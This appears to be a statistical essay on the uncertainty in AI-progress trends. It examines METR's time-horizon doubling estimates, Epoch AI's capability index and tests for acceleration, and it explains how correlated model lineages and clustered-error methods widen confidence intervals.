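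The benefit is probably smaller still for models at opposite ends of the trend, because different tasks determine their horizons. GPT-2 could not run in METR's software for the longer tasks, so METR scored it zero on all of them. Its two-second horizon depends on 66 very short tasks from only five families, and it passed 40% of those tasks. From GPT-4 onwards, every model that METR ran on these short tasks passed at least 97% of them. Drawing different hour-long tasks would therefore change o3's horizon but barely change GPT-2's. The bootstrap allows for this because it resamples both kinds of task.

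METR's published intervals do not allow for errors in the human times, because a resampled task keeps the time METR gave it. If METR overestimates the times for long tasks more than for short ones, the trend line is too steep. From GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes, the horizon doubled 11.7 times. Suppose METR's times are right for the shortest tasks and the overestimate grows steadily to a factor of two at the longest horizon. The true number of doublings is then 10.7, and the doubling time is 226 days instead of 207. In a note on the METR website, one of the paper's authors argues that such errors matter little because the tasks cover a wide range of lengths.

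Such errors matter much more over a short period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 113 days on average. If the later horizon is too high by a factor of two and the earlier one is correct, the true doubling time is 193 days. The same note credits METR's Tom Cunningham with pointing out that misjudged long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. In the January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

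Kwa and colleagues found a probable case of such an error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software. Its human times come from annotators who sorted the problems into broad time brackets. Kwa and colleagues assumed a typical time of 3.9 minutes for problems in the bracket under 15 minutes, but the people they timed on four of these problems took an average of 33 minutes. For the bracket from one to four hours, they assumed 120 minutes, which was close to the 132 minutes they measured on two problems.

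Underestimating how long easy problems take makes weak models look weaker than they are. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while the stronger o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes respectively. The doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. An error of this kind would shorten the estimated doubling time, but six timed problems are a small sample, and other differences between the benchmarks may contribute to the gap.

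### Resampling the models

Kwa and colleagues did resample the models in a separate sensitivity analysis, but for a forecast rather than the doubling time. They extended the trend to a horizon of 167 hours, about one month of human work, and varied one source of error at a time to see how the forecast date changed. These sources included the choice of tasks, attempts and models, noise in the human times, and the settings used to fit the success curves. The central forecast was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

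METR warned that its analysis leaves out future changes in the trend and whether the results apply to real work, which together account for most of METR's uncertainty. It also had little confidence in a trend fitted only to 2024 and 2025, because just seven of the frontier models in its analysis came from those years.

Resampling models one at a time does not account for the deviations that releases in a lineage share. With 12 releases in four lineages of three, a random resample of 12 omits a given release 35% of the time but omits all three members of a given lineage only 3% of the time, so almost every resample still contains that lineage's shared deviation. In the earlier example where all the models in a lineage came out on one date (Layout A), this bootstrap would typically give a standard error of about 0.2 doublings a year, half the true value of 0.42. Where each lineage spanned the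 whole period (Layout B), it would give about twice the true value of 0.12.

A bootstrap also cannot draw models that METR never tested. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI. When it updated the list in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 had no published horizons.

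### A new suite of tasks

METR's move to its January 2026 task suite gives a rough test of the interval. METR removed 15 of the original tasks, revised 53 and added 73, so about a third of the January suite was new. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and the number of record-setting models fell from 17 to 11. It kept the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
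|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend since 2023 became steeper because the early horizons fell and the later ones rose. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 gained 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11%. No error common to all models could have done this. METR published no intervals for the trends since 2024, which rest on even fewer models. (Whether progress really accelerated is a separate question.)

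The new value of 131 days is just inside the old interval, whose lower bound was 129 days. METR points out that the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap substantially. The change should therefore have been smaller than the interval suggests.

By a rough calculation, the old interval implies a standard error of 0.28 doublings a year. If the slope behaved like an average over randomly drawn tasks, replacing this many tasks would typically change it by about 0.17 doublings a year, or 0.26 if the 53 revised tasks count as new. The slope actually changed by 0.58. The different selection of models and new attempts may explain some of this change, but METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, whereas the bootstrap assumes that any new tasks would resemble the old ones.

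The intervals can also be too wide for a particular comparison. When METR changed its task suite, it also changed the software that runs the tests. To check the effect of the new software, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. All five horizons measured with the new software fell within the old intervals. This is weak evidence that the software made little difference, because the intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both systems ran the same tasks. When METR compared scores task by task, it found that GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better with the old software.

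### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the suite

In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how its horizons depend on modelling choices, starting with the correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. METR's fitting procedure had penalised steep success curves, which made all the curves too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it would also have made the trend somewhat too steep. The bootstrap could not reveal the mistake because every round used the same penalty.

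Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the highest horizon on METR's chart, was the most sensitive to such choices because the suite contains few tasks long enough to challenge it. The table shows how its 50% horizon changes with the analysis.

| Analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| All tasks, standard curve | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting all tasks under 15 minutes as passed | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
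| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusting for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the model's horizon falls even though its results are better. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and reach 50% at a shorter task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

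*How to game the METR plot* describes a related effect for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from as few as 14 tasks. The model completed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, but METR originally put its horizon at just under an hour. This was because the model failed every task between two and four hours long, and one curve had to fit both groups.

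Time horizons need adjusting for noise in the human times because the tasks with the longest estimated times are probably the ones whose times METR has overestimated most. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. The adjustment made little difference for models before Claude Opus 4.5. For frontier models, METR roughly estimates that it reduces horizons by 30%, but can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

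About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out usually changes a horizon by no more than 10%. Leaving them out cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mostly because of a few machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 passed four of these on 86% to 100% of attempts, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 had passed them on at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect one horizon.

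METR concludes that reasonable alternative choices mostly leave the horizons within their very wide intervals. This is less reassuring about the trend's slope, because most of the alternatives lower the latest horizons and change earlier ones less. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 came out 295 days after o3, which had a horizon of 121 minutes. The standard estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of 115 days between the two models. The estimate from private tasks implies 161 days if o3's horizon stays the same.

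### A forecast for Claude Opus 4.6

If the time horizon had doubled every 207 days from o3's 121 minutes on 16 April 2025, it would have reached 5.4 hours by 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The two ends of METR's original interval, 240 and 166 days, give 4.7 and 6.9 hours. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

This may not have been a clear miss, because the measurement is so imprecise. According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), METR first put the horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. The March correction lowered the estimate by about a sixth. If the lower end of the interval fell by the same proportion, it would be about 5 hours, and even the forecast of 5.4 hours would be within the interval. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the leading model, and leaders are more likely than other models to have had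 a lucky score.

The change of task suite also complicates the comparison, because the doubling time of 207 days comes from the old tasks while both horizons come from the new ones. If anything, starting the forecast from o3 makes the miss look smaller. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was already above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), so a forecast starting from the trend line would have been even lower than 5.4 hours.

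The gap between 6.9 and 12 hours may arise mainly because 166 to 240 days is a confidence interval for the slope, not a prediction interval. If deviations persist, with yearly shocks of one doubling as in the earlier examples, then after six years of data the 95% prediction interval for a release 295 days after o3 runs from about 1.5 to 20 hours. Measurement errors of half a doubling in each horizon widen it to between 1 and 27 hours. A result of 12 hours is then only about one standard deviation above the forecast, so it isn't enough to tell whether the underlying trend had become steeper.

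Other researchers sometimes use METR's intervals as the full range of possible growth rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI systems speeding up AI research, uses METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, as its range for the growth of time horizons. That range includes uncertainty about the choice of tasks but leaves out uncertainty about the AI models and about persistent shocks. With yearly shocks of one doubling, the 2.7 years of data behind that trend would give an interval of roughly 90 to 240 days, even if METR had measured every horizon perfectly.

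A more elaborate statistical model does not automatically solve this. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, finds a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months (about 113 to 155 days). This is close to METR's own interval. The reanalysis's author says its interval is too narrow because the analysis treats the times humans take on the tasks as known.

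### Two other trends with few points

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates time horizons from models' results on several benchmarks. It infers each task's difficulty from which models pass it, then uses METR's 170 tasks to convert difficulty into the time a human would need. It fits the trend to the best model from each two-month release window and finds that the horizon doubles about every six months. Using one model per window removes many near-duplicates, such as two versions of a model released on the same day, but models from successive windows can still belong to the same lineage.

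Liu and colleagues describe their result as independent confirmation of METR's trend. The agreement is useful because their method infers task difficulty from the models' results instead of assuming that it rises with the time humans need. But they used METR's human times to set the scale, so a systematic error in the times for long tasks would distort both trends in the same direction.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) fits a trend to only five points. They track the size of the smallest model that scores above 60% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, between April 2022 and April 2024. An ordinary regression gave an estimated halving time of 3.3 months, with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 5.1 months. The formula for the interval accounts for having only three degrees of freedom, but it assumes that the five deviations from the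 trend are independent. Each point is also a record, because a model enters the series only if it is smaller than every earlier one that passed the threshold.

The way O'Neill and colleagues selected trends also favours narrow intervals. They started with 298 possible series, each with at least five observations. They kept a series only if its R² was at least 0.50 and its interval was narrower than twice the doubling time, among other conditions, and then chose 12 of the remaining series for their table. Short series usually have wide intervals, so those that pass this filter tend to be the ones whose points happened to lie close to a line.

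The same table gives a doubling time of 6.8 months, with an interval of 6.0 to 7.8 months, for METR's horizons at an 80% success rate. This regression treats 32 models as independent, although four of them are versions of GPT-4. For a projection to 2030, O'Neill and colleagues used only the ten models with "gpt" in their names. All ten come from OpenAI, so their scatter doesn't measure how much the trend would differ at another laboratory.

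## How much evidence there is that progress accelerated

The ECI and METR's time horizons have both risen faster since 2024 than before. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI record rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that, a speed-up of about 90%. For METR's time horizons, it reports a 40% speed-up from October 2024.

METR was more cautious in its original paper. Kwa and colleagues noticed that horizons seemed to double faster in 2024 and 2025, but with only seven frontier models from those years, they could not tell whether this was noise. Models from 2023 onwards, scored without the shortest tasks, gave a doubling time of 172 days, which is within the margin of error of the long-run 207 days. An exploratory fit to 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. The team left a formal test for a change in slope to future work. METR (2026) notes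 that the full series follows a straight line slightly less closely on the revised task suite than on the original.

Acceleration can mean a one-time jump, which lifts every later release above the old trend by the same amount, or a faster pace, which makes the distance from the old trend keep growing. A faster pace matters far more for a long-term forecast.

### A break in 17 records

For its 90% estimate, Epoch AI took the 17 dates between December 2021 and November 2025 on which the ECI record rose. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 possible break dates and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals, 8 April 2024. It then compared this broken line with a single straight line using AIC and BIC, two standard measures of fit that include a penalty for each extra parameter. Lower values are better on both. The broken line had an AIC of 43.6, compared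 with 48.8 for the single line, and a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4. Epoch AI converted the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which would imply an 85% probability that the trend has a break if the prior odds were even.

Both criteria treat the 17 records as independent. If the records held only as much information as seven independent ones, neither criterion would favour the break. They would hold that little if about 40% of each deviation from the trend carried over to the next record, according to the rough formula for evenly spaced releases.

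Only six of the 17 records came before the break. Three of those (Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG) date from December 2021 and January 2022, and each has a 90% interval at least 27 points wide. Epoch AI also resampled the data and got a range of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up.

The usual explanation for the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first ones on 12 September 2024, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break ends earlier, on 19 August. However, a fit made of two lines that must meet cannot represent a jump, so it has to steepen before the jump happens. In the September 2026 scores, Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning and other models, and the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other. These lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards. A fit with joined lines could therefore put the break in spring 2024 even if nothing unusual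 happened until September.

Later releases are a better test, because they could not have influenced the fits. Epoch AI fitted two trends to the 17 records. The table extends both trends into 2026 and compares them with the records set that year, as scored in September.

| Record | Forecast with a break | Forecast from a single line | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) | 157.7 | 153.2 | 156.2 |
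| GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March) | 158.8 | 154.0 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April) | 160.9 | 155.5 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 (9 June) | 162.9 | 156.9 | 162.5 |

The line with a break misses by 0.7 points on average and the single line by 4.8. This is good evidence against one fixed line since 2021, but weaker evidence against a random walk with drift, in which the average pace is constant and shocks last. Extrapolating from Gemini 3 Pro, the last of the 17 records, at the average pace of the whole period gives 161.0 for Claude Fable 5's release date, which is only 1.5 points too low. If yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 5 points, or about one doubling of METR's time horizon, the average pace before and after April 2024 would typically differ by about 5 points a year by chance, compared with the difference of 7 that Epoch AI found.

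### One model above METR's line

The most precise-looking evidence of acceleration in METR's paper concerns a single release, o3. Kwa and colleagues report that o3 lies above the long-run trend (p = 0.006) and that the result holds under other ways of scoring the tasks. They say this may mean the trend was faster in 2024 and early 2025. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance were at work, so its meaning depends on which kinds of chance the calculation includes.

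If the calculation resamples tasks, as METR's intervals do, a p-value of 0.006 means that o3 would rarely fall to the trend line on another set of similar tasks. It would not measure how often a laboratory produces a model that is unusually good for its release date.

Comparing o3 with the scatter of the other 11 models does address that question, but the calculation normally assumes that all the deviations are independent. If the deviations instead carry over fully from each release to the next, and the releases are evenly spaced, the typical miss for the next release is a third larger than the formula gives, and a p-value of 0.006 becomes 0.02 or more. Dependence can also make o3's departure from the trend look smaller than it is. If o3 shares a positive deviation with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, those models pull the fitted line up towards it.

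Readers would also have noticed any other model that stood out this much. Among 12 independent releases, the chance that at least one has a p-value of 0.006 or lower is about 7%. Even if o3 did not stand out by chance, one point above the line is consistent with either a one-time jump or a faster pace of progress.

### Eight curves and four metrics

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most thorough test so far. It used four metrics: the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022; the logarithm of METR's horizons; an index of its own combining results on several mathematics benchmarks; and another of its own based on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. The study fitted eight curves to each metric as functions of t, the time since the first release.

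| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can jump and change |
| Optional break | One line or two, chosen by BIC | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by equal amounts |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
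| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI did not let the five smooth curves bend downwards. The study therefore compares steady progress with several kinds of acceleration, and only the two curves made of straight segments could show a slowdown.

A curve with more parameters will usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It used *expanding-window validation*, which fits each curve to the releases before a cut-off date, measures its errors on later releases, then moves the cut-off forward by one observation and repeats. The first cut-offs were January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the next six months, a compromise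 between making the forecasts demanding and working with a short history.

The reasoning split performed best on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI does not claim a precise growth rate. The broad result held for all four ways of preparing the data.

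On WeirdML, a single line forecast best. One possible reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such a restricted setting. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three metrics that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily reward correct ones. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

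### Overlapping windows and remaining siblings

The validation windows share most of their data. For example, with the record-setters in the September 2026 scores, GPT-5.4 Pro would be a test case in four successive windows, ending with GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex. If its score were lucky, all four errors would be affected. Each release also joins the fitted data once the cut-off passes it. The period from June 2024 to April 2026 contains only three full six-month periods that do not overlap, so a curve that predicts best in many windows may have done so in only three separate periods.

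The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a separate line to reasoning models, because none existed. Epoch AI added that curve to the list after seeing that reasoning models mattered, so it succeeds partly because it was chosen to describe what had already happened.

Epoch AI checked its ranking of curves by leaving out one release at a time. It counted a curve among the best if that curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the trials. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

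Removing one release leaves its siblings in the data, and they may support the same conclusion for the same reason. The pace before reasoning models provides an example. The table starts from the nine record-setting non-reasoning models from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 and adds two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. (GPT-3.5's score comes from the December 2025 edition of the index, the others from September 2026.)

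| Early OpenAI models included | Slope (ECI points a year) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-3.5 only | 6.3 |
| GPT-4 only | 6.4 |
| Neither | 10.8 |

The size of the speed-up depends heavily on two early releases from one company. Removing one model at a time would suggest that the slow pace before 2024 is robust. But removing both releases nearly doubles the earlier slope, so the pace of reasoning models, 14.2 points a year, is only 1.3 times as fast instead of 2.4 times. The higher slope is not a better estimate of progress before 2024, because it leaves out 2023, when the record barely moved.

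The jump depends on them much less. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is 4.9 points above the line through the nine later models, close to the 4.7 points in Epoch AI's fit. The evidence that reasoning models started from a higher level is stronger than the evidence that they have since improved more than twice as fast. The slope of 10.8 suggests that progress had begun to accelerate in early 2024, before any laboratory had released a reasoning model.

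### Curves that agree about the past

The Bayesian reanalysis that found a doubling time of 4.3 months for METR's horizons reaches a more sceptical conclusion about the shape of the trend. The analyst modelled each AI system's ability as a function of its release date, trying a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted the results on METR's revised suite almost equally well, and their predicted chances of success had the same average squared error of 0.067. But their forecasts differed widely. The curve that levels off almost never reached a time horizon of one month, while the other three always did eventually, at different dates.

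A METR researcher replied that the revised suite's results leave out the oldest models, and that most of these curves would probably fit poorly if the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. The analyst then added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well, but the data now had a visible kink that was hard to fit with a single smooth curve. The reanalysis did not try a line with a break, so it did not test Epoch AI's preferred explanation.

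The way the reanalysis compares curves makes near-ties likely. Its main score measures how well individual results can be predicted from the rest. If Claude Opus 4.5's result on one task is left out, its results on all the other tasks still show how capable it is, so the trend over time adds very little to the prediction. Epoch AI's validation tests the trend harder because it leaves out whole releases. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence that the four futures are equally likely, though it is a good reason not to choose between them on fit alone.

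### Do the metrics confirm one another?

Three of Epoch AI's four metrics show the speed-up, but they overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent metrics. The ECI's inputs include METR's time horizons and some of the benchmarks in the mathematics metric, and all three metrics cover many of the same models.

Different benchmarks also tend to rank models similarly, even when they seem to test different skills, so their results are far from independent. Epoch AI compared benchmarks with at least five models in common and found a typical rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

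These correlations partly reflect the passage of time. METR's list runs from GPT-2 to recent models, and almost any test would rank them in the same order. For a claim about acceleration, the relevant correlation is between deviations from the trend. The data that Epoch AI published with its 90% estimate include 26 models with both an ECI score and a METR horizon. Fitting a separate straight line to each metric leaves deviations with a correlation of about 0.8.

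With that correlation, the formula for effective sample size counts the two metrics as 2 / 1.8, or about 1.1, independent ones. Much of the similarity probably reflects real capability, because a model that is strong for its date should do well on both. Their agreement is therefore useful evidence that the speed-up is not a quirk of one test. But it adds hardly any evidence about whether the laboratories would still have sped up under slightly different circumstances, because both metrics cover the same history.

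A shared flaw in the tests could also make both trends appear to accelerate. In Kwa and colleagues' results, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 passed at most 1% of METR's longer software tasks, so their horizons come almost entirely from tasks that take a person less than a minute. The horizons of recent models depend mainly on the longer tasks. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the short tasks do, steady progress would seem to speed up once horizons depended on them. The ECI also relies on different benchmarks for old and new models. Its formula gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope, but assumes that they all follow the same form of S-shaped curve.

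WeirdML uses one set of tasks throughout and shows no speed-up, as this explanation would predict. Epoch AI's explanation predicts the same result, since developers have not trained their models for that kind of test. More tests whose tasks stayed the same from 2023 to 2026 could help distinguish the two explanations, especially in fields other than programming and mathematics.

### One shift seen many times

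The evidence for a change since 2024 does not depend on one laboratory. Without OpenAI's models, the September 2026 scores contain 11 record-setting reasoning models from DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and a line through them rises by 13.9 points a year, compared with 14.2 when OpenAI is included. This result, the successful forecasts for 2026 and the agreement between data preparations make it hard to dismiss the rapid recent progress as a few lucky scores.

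But all these releases come after the same shift. Laboratories began to use reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within a few months of each other, as Epoch AI acknowledges. More releases from after the shift will not separate the effects of these changes unless some laboratories adopt one without the others. A drug trial has the same problem if every patient in one hospital receives the drug and nobody in another does. With thousands of patients, it can show that one hospital had better results, but not whether the drug caused them, because the hospitals may also differ in staff and equipment.

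More releases also cannot show how often such shifts happen. Suppose shifts arrive at random at a constant average rate, and the spread of reasoning models is the only shift in six years of data. The 95% interval for their rate then runs from about one a year to one every 240 years. Ten times as many releases from the same six years would not change that interval.

How long the faster pace will last is similarly uncertain. Suppose that fast periods end at random and that this one has lasted two years so far. Even if such periods lasted only eight months on average, about 5% of them would last at least two years. Kwa and colleagues considered whether training models to carry out long tasks had given a one-time boost, after which growth would slow, but they thought such training was more likely to raise the growth rate overall.

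Whether progress accelerated makes a large difference to forecasts. METR's doubling time is 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the full series. Starting from the same time horizon, two years of growth at the faster rate would produce a horizon about 22 times as long as two years at the slower rate.

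## Widening the interval when releases come in groups

An analyst who knows which releases belong together can allow for their similarity without knowing how strong it is. The simplest methods reduce each group to one point, while more demanding ones estimate the effect of the grouping from the residuals or by resampling. All of them allow arbitrary correlation within known groups but assume none between groups (MacKinnon and Webb, 2020, *When and How to Deal With Clustered Errors in Regression Models*). Most need dozens of groups to work well, and AI trends have only a few.

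### One point per lineage

If a lineage's releases came out at about the same time, the analyst can replace them with a single point at their average date and average log score. A line fitted to these points has two fewer degrees of freedom than there are lineages. The interval then extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the estimate with six lineages, 4.30 with four and 12.7 with three, so an interval from three lineages is rarely useful.

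Giving every lineage the same weight is reasonable if the releases within each lineage are very similar. At a correlation of 0.8, the average of three releases has 87% of the variance of a single release, so a lineage of three should get only slightly more weight than a lineage of one. At a correlation of 0.1, the average has only 40% of the variance of a single release, so equal weights waste information from the larger lineage.

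Keeping one release per lineage is even simpler. With three releases in each lineage, the standard error is 7% larger than with averaging if the correlation is 0.8, and 58% larger if it is 0.1. The analyst should choose the release by a rule that ignores the scores, such as taking the earliest, because keeping the highest-scoring one favours lineages with many releases.

Neither shortcut works for groups that span the whole period. Averaging the four METR releases by company gives one point for OpenAI at day 107.5 and one for Anthropic at day 136.5. Anthropic's point is slightly lower, so a line through the two implies that time horizons halve every 135 days. Averaging removed the growth because all of it was between releases from the same company.

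The analyst can fit a separate line to each group of releases and average the slopes. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe a version by Ibragimov and Müller, which divides the standard deviation of the slopes by the square root of the number of groups, G, to get the standard error of the average, and uses G − 1 degrees of freedom. Each group needs releases on at least two dates, and its slope should be roughly normally distributed, which is hard to check with two or three releases per group.

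### Leaving out one group at a time

Refitting the trend with one group left out at a time shows how much the result depends on each group. With only two companies, leaving out one means fitting the other alone. Anthropic's two releases give a doubling time of 113 days and OpenAI's two give 137 days, compared with 120 days for all four.

A line through two points fits them exactly, so it leaves no residuals from which to judge its error. If each horizon had an independent measurement error of half a doubling and the true doubling time were 120 days, a typical error would put the estimate from OpenAI's pair anywhere from 69 to about 490 days. Even if both companies were improving at the same rate, two estimates this imprecise would be as close as 113 and 137 days less than one time in five, so the close match is partly luck. METR also scored both pairs on the same tasks, so a mistake in the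 times for long tasks would tilt both lines in the same direction.

The two pairs don't contribute equally to the joint slope either. The *leverage* of a release measures how strongly its own score pulls the fitted line towards itself. A release's share of the leverage on the slope is its squared distance from the mean date, divided by the sum of these squared distances over all releases.

| Release left out | Share of the slope's leverage | Doubling time without it |
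|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33% | 158 days |
| o3 | 11% | 111 days |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 124 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 95 days |

The first and last releases account for 85% of the leverage, and both come from Anthropic. Their share is smaller in a longer series. If releases are evenly spaced, it is 80% with five releases, 42% with 12 and 19% with 30.

A high-leverage release also pulls the fitted line toward itself, which shrinks its residual. Claude Opus 4.5 is 0.66 doublings below the line fitted to the other three releases, but a check for large residuals would miss it because it is only 0.16 doublings below the line fitted to all four.

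MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, extend leverage from single observations to whole groups and recommend using it to identify datasets where grouped methods are likely to be unreliable. They also suggest publishing the estimates obtained by leaving out each group in turn. If the estimate can't be computed without some group, they write, readers should probably not believe the original result.

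METR's original trend has a milder form of this problem. Removing OpenAI's models would remove every release from before Anthropic existed, so the remaining trend would cover a shorter, more recent period. A change in slope could then come from the different period as easily as from OpenAI's absence. The ECI trend for reasoning models does better on this check, since its slope hardly changes without OpenAI.

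### Cluster-robust standard errors

Economists usually handle groups with *cluster-robust standard errors*. These keep the ordinary least-squares slope and change only its estimated error. The exact variance of the slope contains a covariance for every pair of releases. The cluster-robust formula sets the covariances between groups to zero and replaces those within groups with products of residuals:

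SE² = c · Σ_g [Σ_{i in g} (xᵢ − x̄)·êᵢ]² / [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]²

Here êᵢ is the residual of release i. The analyst multiplies each residual by the release's distance from the mean date, sums the products within each group g, squares each sum and adds the squares. Statisticians call this a *sandwich* formula because its matrix version puts the estimated covariances between two copies of the same matrix. The factor c is a small-sample correction, equal to G(n − 1) / [(G − 1)(n − 2)] for a line fitted to n releases.

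For the four METR releases, Anthropic's total is 13.2 and OpenAI's is −13.2. Least squares always makes the totals add up to zero, so two groups provide only one independent piece of information about the error. The formula gives a standard error of 0.00073 doublings a day, less than half the 0.00159 from the standard regression formula.

An analyst who multiplied this standard error by 1.96 would report a doubling time of 103 to 145 days and might believe that the method had made the interval safer. The usual rule is to use G − 1 degrees of freedom, which here means one degree of freedom and a multiplier of 12.7. The interval then runs from a slight decline in time horizons to a doubling every 57 days.

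Even with the larger multiple, the formula usually understates the error when groups are few, because the residuals it uses are too small. In Layout A, the invented example of four lineages with three same-day releases each, the first and last lineages affect the slope most, but their average residuals have only 30% of the variance of their true average errors. Even with the correction factor of 1.47, the formula's variance estimate averages only half the true variance.

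Bell and McCaffrey proposed two better corrections in 2002. One, called CV2, enlarges each group's residuals according to the group's leverage, which makes the estimated variance right on average if the errors are independent and equally variable. It is usually paired with a *Satterthwaite approximation*, which calculates the degrees of freedom from the dates and the grouping. The result can be far below G − 1, and in Layout A it is 1.5 instead of 3 because the error estimate depends mostly on the first and last lineages.

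The other correction, CV3, enlarges the residuals further. It is equivalent to a *jackknife*, which uses the slopes b̂₍g₎ obtained by leaving out each group in turn:

SE² = [(G − 1)/G] · Σ_g (b̂₍g₎ − b̂)²

The refits from the previous check therefore give a standard error with almost no extra work. The table compares the methods in Layout A, where the true standard error is 0.42 doublings a year and the true doubling time is 122 days. CV1 is the basic formula above. Each method's standard error in the table is the square root of its average variance estimate.

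| Method | Typical standard error | Multiple | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula, ignoring lineages | 0.21 | 2.23 | 105–145 days |
| CV1 | 0.29 | 3.18 | 93–177 days |
| CV2 with Satterthwaite | 0.42 | 6.0 | 66–740 days |
| CV3 | 0.64 | 3.18 | 73–378 days |
| Line through four lineage averages | 0.42 | 4.30 | 76–302 days |

CV3 tends to make the interval too wide rather than too narrow. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) cites Hansen's result that a closely related jackknife never underestimates the variance on average, whatever the correlation within groups and however unequal their sizes. Simulations also support this. MacKinnon and colleagues conclude that tests based on CV3 are typically the most reliable of the three, though sometimes too cautious.

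The line through the averages does even better in Layout A because it makes a stronger assumption, that every lineage's average is equally variable. This is plausible if the lineages are of similar size. The cluster-robust methods allow each lineage its own variance, and four variances are hard to estimate from only four lineages.

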